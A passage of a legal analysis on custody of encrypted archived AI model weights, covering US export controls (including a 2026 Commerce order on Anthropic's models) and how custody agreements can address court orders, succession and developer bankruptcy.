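US export rules no longer contain an obvious general control on archived weights, although a particular model could still fall under another entry in the regulations. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put controls on some model weights, but the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. A new BIS rule formally rescinded it in November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The new rule mainly concerns advanced chips and remote access to computing power, and BIS (2026) did not mention weights or keys in its announcement.

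The government can also act against one company without changing the general rules. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to export or transfer its Mythos and Fable models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the restriction covered foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States". It applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones that quickly, so it shut off the models for everybody.

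On 26 June, the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. The law firm Mayer Brown, in an analysis also on Mondaq, says the department's claim of authority over an AI model is novel and points out that BIS had long advised that remote use of cloud software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued over the directive, but Anthropic cooperated with the government instead of going to court.

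That dispute concerned models in use, but a similar letter covering archived models might stop the developer from sending a replacement share to a foreign custodian or letting a foreign employee help with decryption. Shares already abroad would be less of a problem, because the access-information rule applies when someone transfers a share. The developer should still avoid an arrangement that depends on sending new shares abroad at short notice.

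No public ruling or BIS guidance seems to address whether sending one key share abroad needs a licence. Under the rules as worded in December 2026, it probably does not if the weights are uncontrolled, or if they are controlled but the share cannot lead to an unlicensed release. A developer could ask BIS for an advisory opinion before sending the share. It would also need to watch for new federal rules on advanced models. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the Trump administration had not published its framework for such models, and that it was unclear whether the framework would stop developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

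### What a custody agreement can settle

A contract cannot override a court order, but it can reduce confusion when one arrives. It should state when the custodian must release her share of the key, and the same conditions should apply to every request, whether or not a court is involved. A term requiring custodians to refuse because a judge has asked is the kind most likely to lead to a contempt finding.

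The agreement can require the custodian to tell the developer within a day about any demand she receives, unless the law forbids it. It should not require her to break a secrecy order or to destroy her share when officers arrive, since either could be a crime. The developer can promise to tell all the custodians if it receives an order, though a judge might forbid that, as Grant's case shows.

A custodian needs her own lawyer because the developer may want her to resist an order that she would prefer to obey. The agreement can name a lawyer in her country and set aside money for fees, so that she can raise every objection at the first hearing. The developer can also agree to cover her other costs, but this would not protect her from prison, and some courts may not let the developer pay her criminal fines.

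The succession terms should cover the death, resignation or insolvency of a custodian. The replacement should normally be in the same country, or in another country that would then have no more than two custodians. The developer also needs to decide who can instruct the custodians if it closes. In a US bankruptcy, a trustee would probably take over the developer's rights under the contract and might want to sell the weights to pay creditors. US bankruptcy law generally overrides terms that strip a company of its rights because it has become insolvent. A developer that wants a museum or university to inherit the archive would therefore be safer transferring the weights, and the right to instruct custodians, while it is still solvent.

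The agreement can also specify who should respond to an order. The custodian can promise to tell the authorities that the developer has the ciphertext and can supply one model, and to ask them to approach the developer first. The UK rule that notices should normally go to a company before its employees may not protect an outside custodian. If the authorities insist on her help, the agreement can require her to take part in a supervised decryption of the named model and to surrender her share only if the order leaves her no alternative. She would still have to obey a valid order addressed to her.
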